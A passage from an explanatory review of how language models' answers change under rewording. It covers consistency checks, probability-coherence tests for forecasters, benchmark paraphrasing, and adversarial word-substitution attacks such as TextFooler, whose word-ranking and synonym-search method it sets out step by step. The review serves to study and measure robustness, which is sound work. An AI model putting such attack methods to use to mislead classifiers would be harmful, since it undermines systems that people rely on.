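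| Edit | Pronouns | Names | Maths problems | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capital letters | 7.6 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive | 26.2 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Casual style | 15.8 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Singaporean English | 15.8 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Negation | 24.4 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

Fluent changes of style or syntax generally hurt performance more than misspellings, which robustness tests have often relied on. Changes to capital letters are an exception in the task of finding names, because capitals help identify them. Negation changes the correct answer for only some examples, about half of those in the pronoun task, so models can fail by being either oversensitive or undersensitive to it. On the mathematics problems, the models were sometimes undersensitive, overlooking a condition that the edit had changed or even reversed.

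The comparison between edits is not quite even, because rewriting a sentence in a casual style changes much more of it than misspelling one word. Small differences also mean little with 100 examples. On mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 1% for spelling and 4% for style, a difference of three problems. Otmakhova and colleagues ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run, so some of these two models' flips would probably have happened without any edit. That may partly explain why DeepSeek R1 had the worst average on the names task, at 13.0%.

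### Checks on the relation between answers

FLUKE requires a correct answer for every edited example. Software engineers often avoid needing correct answers by checking only how two outputs relate, which they call metamorphic testing. CheckList's invariance and directional tests came from this practice. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes about 550,000 such checks, using the 36 kinds of change in LLMORPH. The three models tested violated the expected relation in 18% of cases on average, and GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%.

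These rates are overestimates, because an edit sometimes changes the right answer by accident. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a review of the same work, reports that people examined 937 violations and judged about 62% to be real faults. If that share is typical, the true average would be closer to 11%.

A relation can also hold between two different questions. If a model says that a rose is red, it should answer yes to "Is the rose red?" Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, wrote a program that generates such follow-up questions. It takes a question and its correct answer, uses a parser to find the subject, verb and object, and rearranges them. For a picture with the question "What room is this?" and the answer "bathroom", it produces three kinds of implied question:

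- an equivalent one, "Is this a bathroom?" (yes)
- a necessary condition, "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" (yes)
- one that the answer excludes, "Is this a kitchen?" (no)

The program turns the SQuAD question "When did Zhenjin die?" and its answer, "1285", into the implied question "Who died in 1285?" One model got the date right but answered the implied question with "Kublai", Zhenjin's father. The program could generate at least one implied question for about 67% of the picture questions and 73% of the SQuAD questions.

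To check that the implications were valid, the researchers showed online workers the original question and answer, but not the picture or passage. The workers could decline to answer if they lacked the information. They answered 99% of the implied questions about pictures, and 97% of those answers were right. They answered only 13% of a control set of other questions about the same pictures. The results for the SQuAD passages were similar.

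Three models that answer questions about pictures gave the implied answer between 72.5% and 75.0% of the time, and four SQuAD models did so between 70.9% and 72.9% of the time. The picture models did worst when asked about an answer that their first answer had ruled out, especially when it was a number. For example, a model that counts one bird should say no to "Are there 2 birds?" The three models said no to such number questions 35%, 22% and 32% of the time, although guessing would give 50%. The model that scored 22% has a special component for counting. The models had apparently learned to give numbers as answers but not to use them in questions, since numbers appear in 12.3% of the dataset's answers but only 0.3% of its questions.

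### One fact in several phrasings

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, which tests whether a model completes a fact the same way when the wording changes. For example, a model should name the same channel for "*Homeland* originally aired on ___" and "*Homeland* premiered on ___". ParaRel has 328 phrasings of 38 relations, such as where a person was born. Experts wrote the phrasings or collected them from earlier resources and Wikipedia. Students who checked a sample agreed that 95.5% of the pairs were paraphrases.

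Elazar and colleagues measured consistency on the 31 relations for which each subject has one right answer. They let the model choose only from the possible answers for each relation, which makes the task easier. A fact with n phrasings gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs of phrasings, and consistency is the share of pairs with matching answers. The table includes a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation.

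| Model | Accuracy in one standard phrasing | Consistency | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |

The baseline is perfectly consistent but usually wrong. Its strict accuracy is slightly higher than RoBERTa-large's, even though RoBERTa-large is almost twice as accurate on the standard phrasing.

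Later models improved more in accuracy than in consistency. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, on a cleaned version of ParaRel. Increasing the model size from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters raised accuracy from 67% to 75%, but consistency only from 67% to 71%.

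Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from the test. The original ParaRel listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of one games console, and the cleaned version drops such duplicates. But the cleaned version still allows both "Glasgow" and "Scotland" as birthplaces, so a model that answers "Glasgow" to one wording and "Scotland" to another counts as inconsistent even if both are true. Filling templates automatically also produces awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Hagström and colleagues found that unnatural wording lowered the consistency of every model they tested.

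Agreement between paraphrases also doesn't measure undersensitivity, which is when a model keeps its answer even though a change in meaning should alter it. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) tested RoBERTa-large on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The model changed its answer for 8.4% of pairs when one sentence was paraphrased. When one sentence in a matching pair was changed to mean the opposite, the model kept its answer for 84.2% of those pairs.

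### Rules of logic and probability

Checks between answers are most useful when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed them for models that may outperform their testers. The tester needs a rule for how the true answers must be related when the inputs are related in a given way. For example, Argentina's chance of getting through the group stage of a World Cup must be at least as high as its chance of winning the tournament. If a model's forecasts break this rule, at least one is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which.

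Suppose a model gives a 0.6 probability of rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 0.5 probability of no rain. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. At least one of the answers must be wrong, though the sum doesn't show whether it is the first, the second or both.

Someone could also profit from the mistake by selling the model two tickets at prices that match its probabilities. One costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains, and the other costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it doesn't. The model would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

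Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on forecasting questions. The table shows how often each model strongly violated a rule.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts move the right way over time (a sprint record can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

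The scoring exaggerates how much harder the last rule, a form of Bayes' rule, is than the others. A violation of the negation rule counted as strong only if it exceeded 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference before applying that threshold, so a difference above 0.04 was enough. When they repeated identical questions, they found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations.

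Rare faults also turned up in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far better than any person at the game. Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns does not change who is winning, provided castling is impossible. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and its scores for equivalent positions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 random positions. For 78 of 1,560 suspects in a test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5 refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

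Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten rules and scored violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee. They assumed a particular kind of automated market, in which the guaranteed profit from probabilities p for an event and q for its opposite is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, V is about 0.01, the threshold for a failure. For p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, p + q also differs from 1 by 0.1, but V is about 0.06. The larger penalty makes sense because a probability of 0.89 implies 0.11 for the opposite, eleven times the stated 0.01.

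OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation rule on 58% of questions from prediction markets and the paraphrase rule on 56%. More recent models do better on the negation rule, which is the simplest. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) cites near-perfect results for GPT-5 on probabilities of an event and its opposite. But *Latent Coherence* (2026) found about a 4.5-fold difference in coherence among seven leading models on a more complex rule, which requires the probability of an event to equal the weighted average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance. Persistent violations were a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

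*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes asking for related probabilities in separate chats from asking for them all in one chat. The single chat is a weaker test, because the model can make later answers consistent with earlier ones.

Paleka and colleagues also tested whether more consistent models forecast better. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Across their forecasters, the correlation between Brier score and overall inconsistency ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the measure and on which of two question sets they used. Error rates on MMLU, which does not test forecasting, correlated at 0.38 and 0.55 on the same two sets. Part of the link is therefore probably because stronger models do better at most things.

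Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the trader's profit under a chosen rule. Violations of that rule fell, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other rules reliably improved. Fluri and colleagues had earlier prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

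A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks, even though its answers carry no information. *Beyond Calibration* gives a similar example for questions with three possible labels. A system that gives each label a probability of 1/3, and its negation 2/3, passes every check in that study but provides no information about which label is right.

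## Automatic word-substitution attacks and whether they preserve meaning

In CheckList and the consistency checks, a tester chooses the edits before seeing how the model responds. For each input, an automatic attack instead searches for an edit that makes the model fail. The edited input is called an adversarial example. Most attacks on text replace words with near-synonyms, and a successful attack counts against the model only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged.

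### How TextFooler works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that many later studies examine. It needs the model's answers and probabilities but not its internal workings. Let F(X) be the probability that the model gives to the correct label of a text X. TextFooler deletes each word w in turn and scores its importance as

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w).

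If deleting the word changes the model's answer, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the new answer.

TextFooler skips common words such as "the" and works through the rest from most to least important. For each word, it looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms in a table that represents words as lists of numbers, with synonyms close together. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word, then tries each remaining one in the sentence. Another network scores how similar the new sentence is to the old one, and TextFooler discards candidates that score too low.

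If any surviving candidate changes the model's answer, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

For example, one film review complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an older type of network then labelled the review positive.

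The table shows how the attack affected BERT on 1,000 test examples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
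| Inference (MNLI) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

### Whether people think the meaning survives

Jin and colleagues had two native speakers check 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered inference examples. The labels people gave the altered texts matched the original labels for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the inference examples. The researchers also described some substitutions that changed the meaning. A sentence about a kid running implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". If the attack changes "kid" to "girl", a model that stops answering "follows" is right, but the attack counts the changed answer as a success.

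In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) thought that earlier studies were wrong to ask people whether sentences were "similar", because two sentences that differ by a few words can seem similar even if they mean different things. They asked people instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28 and those of another attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that stands for "agree". In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT labelled the new version negative, which seems a reasonable reading.

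Morris and colleagues then kept the search the same but used people's ratings to set stricter filters. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, stricter filters | Attack success, original filters | Attack success, stricter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
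| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word filter made the most difference. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on the short film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence filter raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker to only 11.6%. Much of TextFooler's original success therefore depended on words that were not close synonyms. But strict filters also discard some good replacements, so the low success rates don't prove that BERT handles nearly all valid rewordings correctly.

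A change in meaning matters less if the correct label stays the same. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this with 378 people and nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. People gave the right label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The results varied widely between attacks:

| Attack | People gave the right label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
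|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

Most of TextFooler's edits to reviews are acceptable if only the correct answer must stay the same, even though people thought the edits altered the meaning. BAE and CLARE did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Both use a BERT-like network to suggest words that fit the context, but such a network doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. For example, "dull" fits "the film was ___" as well as "superb" does.

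The search also tends to select substitutions that change the correct answer, because it stops when the model's answer changes, and an accurate model's answer changes when the correct answer does. Even a filter that lets through only a few such substitutions can therefore result in many false successes.

Substitutions written by people have the same problem. The 2021 study *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* compared the two under similar restrictions and found the machine-made examples about as natural and grammatical as those written by people.

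### What annotators rejected from Adversarial GLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used people's judgements to build a benchmark from attack outputs. They ran 14 kinds of attack on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They report that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled people, but their detailed figures show that automatic filters removed most of these examples before anyone read them. The filters dropped examples that did not also fool two other models, and examples in which the attack changed more than 15% of the words.

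Five annotators then labelled each remaining example. Wang and colleagues kept an example only if at least four annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original. The table gives the share of examples that failed this check, calculated from the filter rates for five word-level attacks. TextBugger, one of the five, mainly introduces misspellings.

| Task | All five attacks | TextFooler | TextBugger |
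|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 53% | 63% | 22% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 71% | 78% | 35% |
| Inference (RTE) | 58% | 57% | 26% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 70% | 75% | 54% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 68% | 71% | 45% |

So annotators rejected between half and three quarters of the examples they saw, not 90%. Even that range overstates the attacks' effect, because annotators would have rejected some unaltered examples too. On ordinary MNLI examples, qualified annotators were right 80.4% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, about a quarter of those examples would get fewer than four correct votes out of five.

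TextFooler's rejection rate on sentiment is much higher than Dyrmishi and colleagues' results suggest. The four-vote rule explains only part of the gap. The rest may come from keeping only examples that fooled several models, since the correct label is more likely to have changed in those examples.

Models did badly on the finished benchmark, Adversarial GLUE, which also includes hand-written tests. ELECTRA, which Wang and colleagues had not used to select the examples, averaged 93.2 on GLUE and 41.7 on Adversarial GLUE. This shows that different models share some weaknesses. The benchmark contains only the attacks that worked on other models, so ELECTRA's score doesn't mean it would fail on more than half of ordinary rewordings. For every attack, fewer than 11% of the inputs produced an example that passed all the filters.

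### Paraphrase and translation can change the answer too

Rewriting the whole sentence avoids awkward synonyms, but it can change the property a model has to predict. Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, trained classifiers to predict such properties and compared their predictions before and after a program rewrote the texts.

Translating Spanish tweets into English barely changed the balance of positive and negative predictions. Translating reviews into English raised the share that a classifier attributed to men, from 56% to 64% for Italian reviews and from 49% to 61% for German ones. Paraphrasing English reviews also raised this share. Paraphrasing tweets sharply reduced the number classified as hateful. In one case, the paraphrasing program had dropped the word "savage" from an insult.

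However, Bianchi and colleagues used classifiers rather than people, and a classifier that is oversensitive to wording could produce some of these shifts by itself.

### A corrected success rate

Gupta and colleagues, who also retested the old challenge sets, argue that the usual measure exaggerates how well attacks work. It takes the inputs that a model originally got right and counts the share for which the attack finds an edit that makes the answer wrong. Gupta and colleagues add two conditions. An altered text x′ counts as a success only if

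- the model's answer to x′ is wrong by the original label,
- the correct label of x′ is the same as before, and
- a detector fails to recognise x′ as an attack.

They used GPT-4 to check whether the label had changed. They fine-tuned BERT as a detector to tell ordinary examples from TextFooler's versions of them. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of the ordinary examples in MNLI and 0.8% of those in AG News.

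With the detector in place, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on MNLI, fell from 94.9% to 6%. The detector had been trained on TextFooler's outputs, however. DeepWordBug, which changes letters, is a fairer test because its outputs were not in the training data. Its success rate still fell by 51.5 percentage points on MNLI and 20.3 on AG News. BAE evaded the detector more often, but on MNLI it also changed the correct label more often than the other attacks did.

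The corrected measure is relevant to security because it shows whether the attack would get past a system with a simple defence. The detector is irrelevant to robustness to rewording, because a model that gives a wrong answer to a fair rewording is oversensitive even if another program would have flagged the text.

The rate at which attacks change the correct label is more relevant. On MNLI, it averaged about 40% for three of the five attacks. On AG News, it ranged from 11% to 32%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's judgements were wrong 10–20% of the time, so its mistakes could account for most of the lowest rates, but the MNLI rates are too high for that.

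### Attacks on newer models

Some researchers still count a word-substitution attack as successful whenever a correct answer becomes wrong, without checking that the original label still applies to the altered text. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), which describes TextFooler, defines success this way.

Large language models often return an answer without the probabilities that TextFooler uses to rank words. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) compares attacks that can work without these probabilities. One replaces many words at once until the answer changes, then restores as many original words as it can while keeping the answer wrong. Another prompts the language model itself to substitute synonyms, and tries up to twenty times.

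Preserving meaning is still difficult for such attacks. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o checked film reviews altered by five attacks on BERT that use only the model's answers, and judged that 61–66% kept their original meaning. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly, so its own errors are unlikely to account for all the reviews it judged to have changed meaning.

Small edits alone seem to have little effect on larger models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that an attack using fixed instructions for such edits changed at most about 1% of the correct classifications by the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama 3. Rewriting that adapted to the model's responses often succeeded. However, only a language model checked whether the meaning was preserved, and the Llama-based checker gave high scores to some rewrites that kept just fragments of the original.

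Other model judges do better. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with two people at judging whether two texts mean the same, using 150 examples. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, about the same as the 0.63 between the two people. This level of agreement still leaves many disputed cases, and an attack's search may find more of them than ordinary rewording would.

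### What a worst-case search can show

A single valid adversarial example is enough to show that a model's answer depends on wording. One of the attacks that passed Morris and colleagues' stricter filters changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a review that recommended buying the soundtrack instead. BERT's label changed from negative to positive, although the advice was the same.

An attack's success rate doesn't show how often users would meet such an error. Suppose that a sentence has m acceptable rewordings and that the model fails on each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one rewording fails is

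1 − (1 − q)^m.

If three words in a sentence each have ten acceptable synonyms, there are 11³ − 1 = 1,330 ways to reword it. If each rewording independently has a probability q = 0.1% of causing an error, the chance that at least one does is about 74%. An attack that tried them all would succeed on about three quarters of such sentences, while a user who picked one rewording at random would see an error once in a thousand times. Real failures are not independent, and TextFooler can miss some because it doesn't try every combination.

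The success of Jin and colleagues' attack depends heavily on its search for which words to replace. When they chose those words at random but changed the same share of words, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Even then, the program chose the replacements to mislead the model. The edits were also partly specific to BERT: two older networks correctly classified 84% and 85% of the edited long film reviews that BERT had misclassified. Someone rewording a review has no reason to look for words that mislead a particular model, so estimating how often users would see errors requires a sample of rewordings that people actually write.

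## Rewording the benchmarks given to large language models

An automatic attack searches for the rewording on which a particular model does worst. Rewording a benchmark means applying the same kinds of edit to every question, regardless of the model's answers, and comparing the new score with the old one. This better measures how ordinary changes in wording affect a model, as long as the edits don't change the correct answers and the scoring recognises them. Several well-known results depend on edits or scoring that did not fully meet these conditions.

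### Layout and instructions

Early studies left the questions alone and changed the prompt around them. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout. They changed the capitalization of labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", the punctuation and spacing around them, and the style of the option numbers, such as "(A)" or "[A]". They tried ten randomly chosen layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and recorded the spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy.

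The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. For GPT-3.5, a search through 320 layouts found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Spreads were still sizeable for larger models, for models trained to follow instructions, and when prompts included more solved examples.

Changing the layout could also change which of two models scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, switching to another layout put the other model ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions changed models' scores and ranking, and argued against testing models with a single prompt.

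### How much of the spread came from the scoring

For their main results, Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers to each question and took the most probable one as its choice, rather than using what the model wrote. This method can fail when a template leads the model to begin its reply with something other than one of those answers, such as a full sentence.

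In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scoring had exaggerated the problem. They had GPT-4o write 12 versions of the instructions and gave them to seven models on six benchmarks. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they scored four open models by ranking the options' probabilities. They also let all seven models write answers freely and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge each answer against the correct one. The table shows the results for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

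| | Option probabilities | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| Average rank correlation of the four open models between templates | 0.30 | 0.92 |

With probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90% and varied little. Hua and colleagues report a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the true range is presumably 0.017.

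Scorers other than language models can also avoid the problem. On the MATH benchmark, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and the models' ranking was as stable with it as with the language model judge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) kept probability scoring but gave each option the probability of its most likely paraphrase. This narrowed the gap between models' scores in English and Spanish, typically by lowering the higher score and raising the lower one, which suggests that some options had received higher probabilities because of their exact phrasing.

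Even with better scoring, the ranking of the four open models remained unstable on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Their average rank correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. With so few models, though, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers, 50 per template. The table shows the share of questions that the model got right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12.

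| Benchmark | Model | Same result with every template |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues took these figures as evidence that templates have little effect. But for 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. People marked these answers, so rigid scoring can't be the cause. Gemma-2's average on ARC-Challenge was almost constant even though 14% of the sampled questions flipped between right and wrong, because gains and losses offset each other. A high figure also doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows the answers. GPT-4.1 mini gets most of SimpleQA's short factual questions wrong, so much of its 88% probably comes from consistently wrong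 answers.

Model judges can be sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judges' instructions and found low agreement between the resulting verdicts. This is less of a concern for Hua and colleagues' comparison, because they used the same judging instructions for all 12 templates and the verdicts closely matched human verdicts.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

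These experiments all left the question itself unchanged. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, reworded the questions in MMLU, in a sample of 1,000 from SQuAD, and in AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with open-ended questions. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write two new versions of each benchmark, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. The table shows the average loss across 23 models.

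| Benchmark | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, in points) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues concluded that models depend more on particular words than on grammar. That conclusion requires the synonyms to preserve meaning, and an example in the paper suggests they may not. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The synonym version changes the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit".

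"Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, and "expectancy-value" is another theory in psychology. A student who had learned these names would have to work out what the new phrases meant. That is possible here, because a ladder also suggests an order, but the question is now harder and no longer tests quite the same knowledge. The researchers had told the rewriting model to keep specialist terms, but in this case it didn't. Some of the 7.72 points lost may therefore come from faulty edits. The loss of 1.64 points is a better estimate of sensitivity to rewording, because the rearranged version still says "Hierarchy of needs". For SQuAD, the researchers required the answer to stay word for word in the passage, and the two kinds of edit had much more similar effects.

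Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words. The correlation between size and loss was 0.84, which Kostić and colleagues took as evidence that size can make models more fragile. But a model that scores little better than guessing has little to lose. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the loss can be compared with how far each model's original score was above the 25% expected from guessing:

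| Model | Original accuracy | Loss from synonyms | Loss as a share of the score above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

By this measure, the largest model was no more fragile than the smallest. GPT-OSS-120b, which had the highest original score of the 23 models, lost 16%. The models may have lost nearly the same share because the edits spoiled about a fifth of the questions for every model, or because all the models were about equally sensitive to unfamiliar words. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

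The models' ranking on MMLU barely changed with either kind of edit, but changed somewhat more on the other two benchmarks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for 34 models on six paraphrased benchmarks, where accuracy shifted but the ranking stayed largely the same.

### Typing errors, padding and paraphrase

Kostić and colleagues designed their edits to produce fluent English, which users often don't write. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues compared fluent and careless changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Their word-level edits include typing errors, extra spaces and the deletion of common words such as "the". Their padding edits add quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, and their augmentation edits add material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. They used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases. The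 table shows how many points each model lost to the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

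Because each figure is for the worst edit of its type, a typical edit would do less damage. The researchers checked samples of the edited questions with a model judge, and three experts checked samples of the riskiest edits. The edited questions kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases judged. But a question can keep all its information and still be harder to read, as one without its common words surely is.

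*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found somewhat smaller losses from errors in French text. At the higher of two intensities, three kinds of surface error lowered six models' accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 points on average. Keyboard typos lowered it most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points.

Most models in Brittlebench lost very little accuracy when the questions were paraphrased. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made some questions easier by putting them in more standard language. Tran similarly warns that free paraphrasing can raise accuracy as well as lower it. A small average loss could therefore hide larger gains and losses.

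GPT-5 lost 5.66 points, while none of the six open models lost more than 1.2. The researchers ran GPT-5 with as little reasoning as the system allows and asked for only the letter of the answer. They note that many evaluators use this setting because their computing power is limited. The result is relevant to people who use GPT-5 that way, but it doesn't show how the model would do with more reasoning. They also ran each prompt only once, so some of the loss could be random variation.

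A single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change in order, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores, so it does not necessarily conflict with the stable rankings found in the larger studies. Some types of edit changed the order more than others. Without solved examples in the prompt, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or blank lines, and 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation.

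Some paraphrases also give the reader more work. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used puzzles about which objects are in front of or behind others. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of OpenAI's models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the statements lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. The rewriting replaced relations with their converses, so that "A is in front of B" became "B is behind A". The two sentences mean the same thing, but a reader putting all the objects in order has to reverse some of the relations first.

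### Small changes in the average and many changed answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tracked individual questions as well as average scores. They used GPT-4.1 mini to paraphrase questions from four benchmarks and discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original. They then checked meaning automatically in two ways, by asking a language model whether both versions requested exactly the same information and by testing whether each version followed from the other. When people judged about 1,250 pairs, agreement was between 92% and 98%, depending on the benchmark.

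Thirteen models answered the questions, with settings chosen to prevent random variation. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, and never by more than 7.3. The table shows the results in per cent for GPT-4.1, one of the most accurate models in the study.

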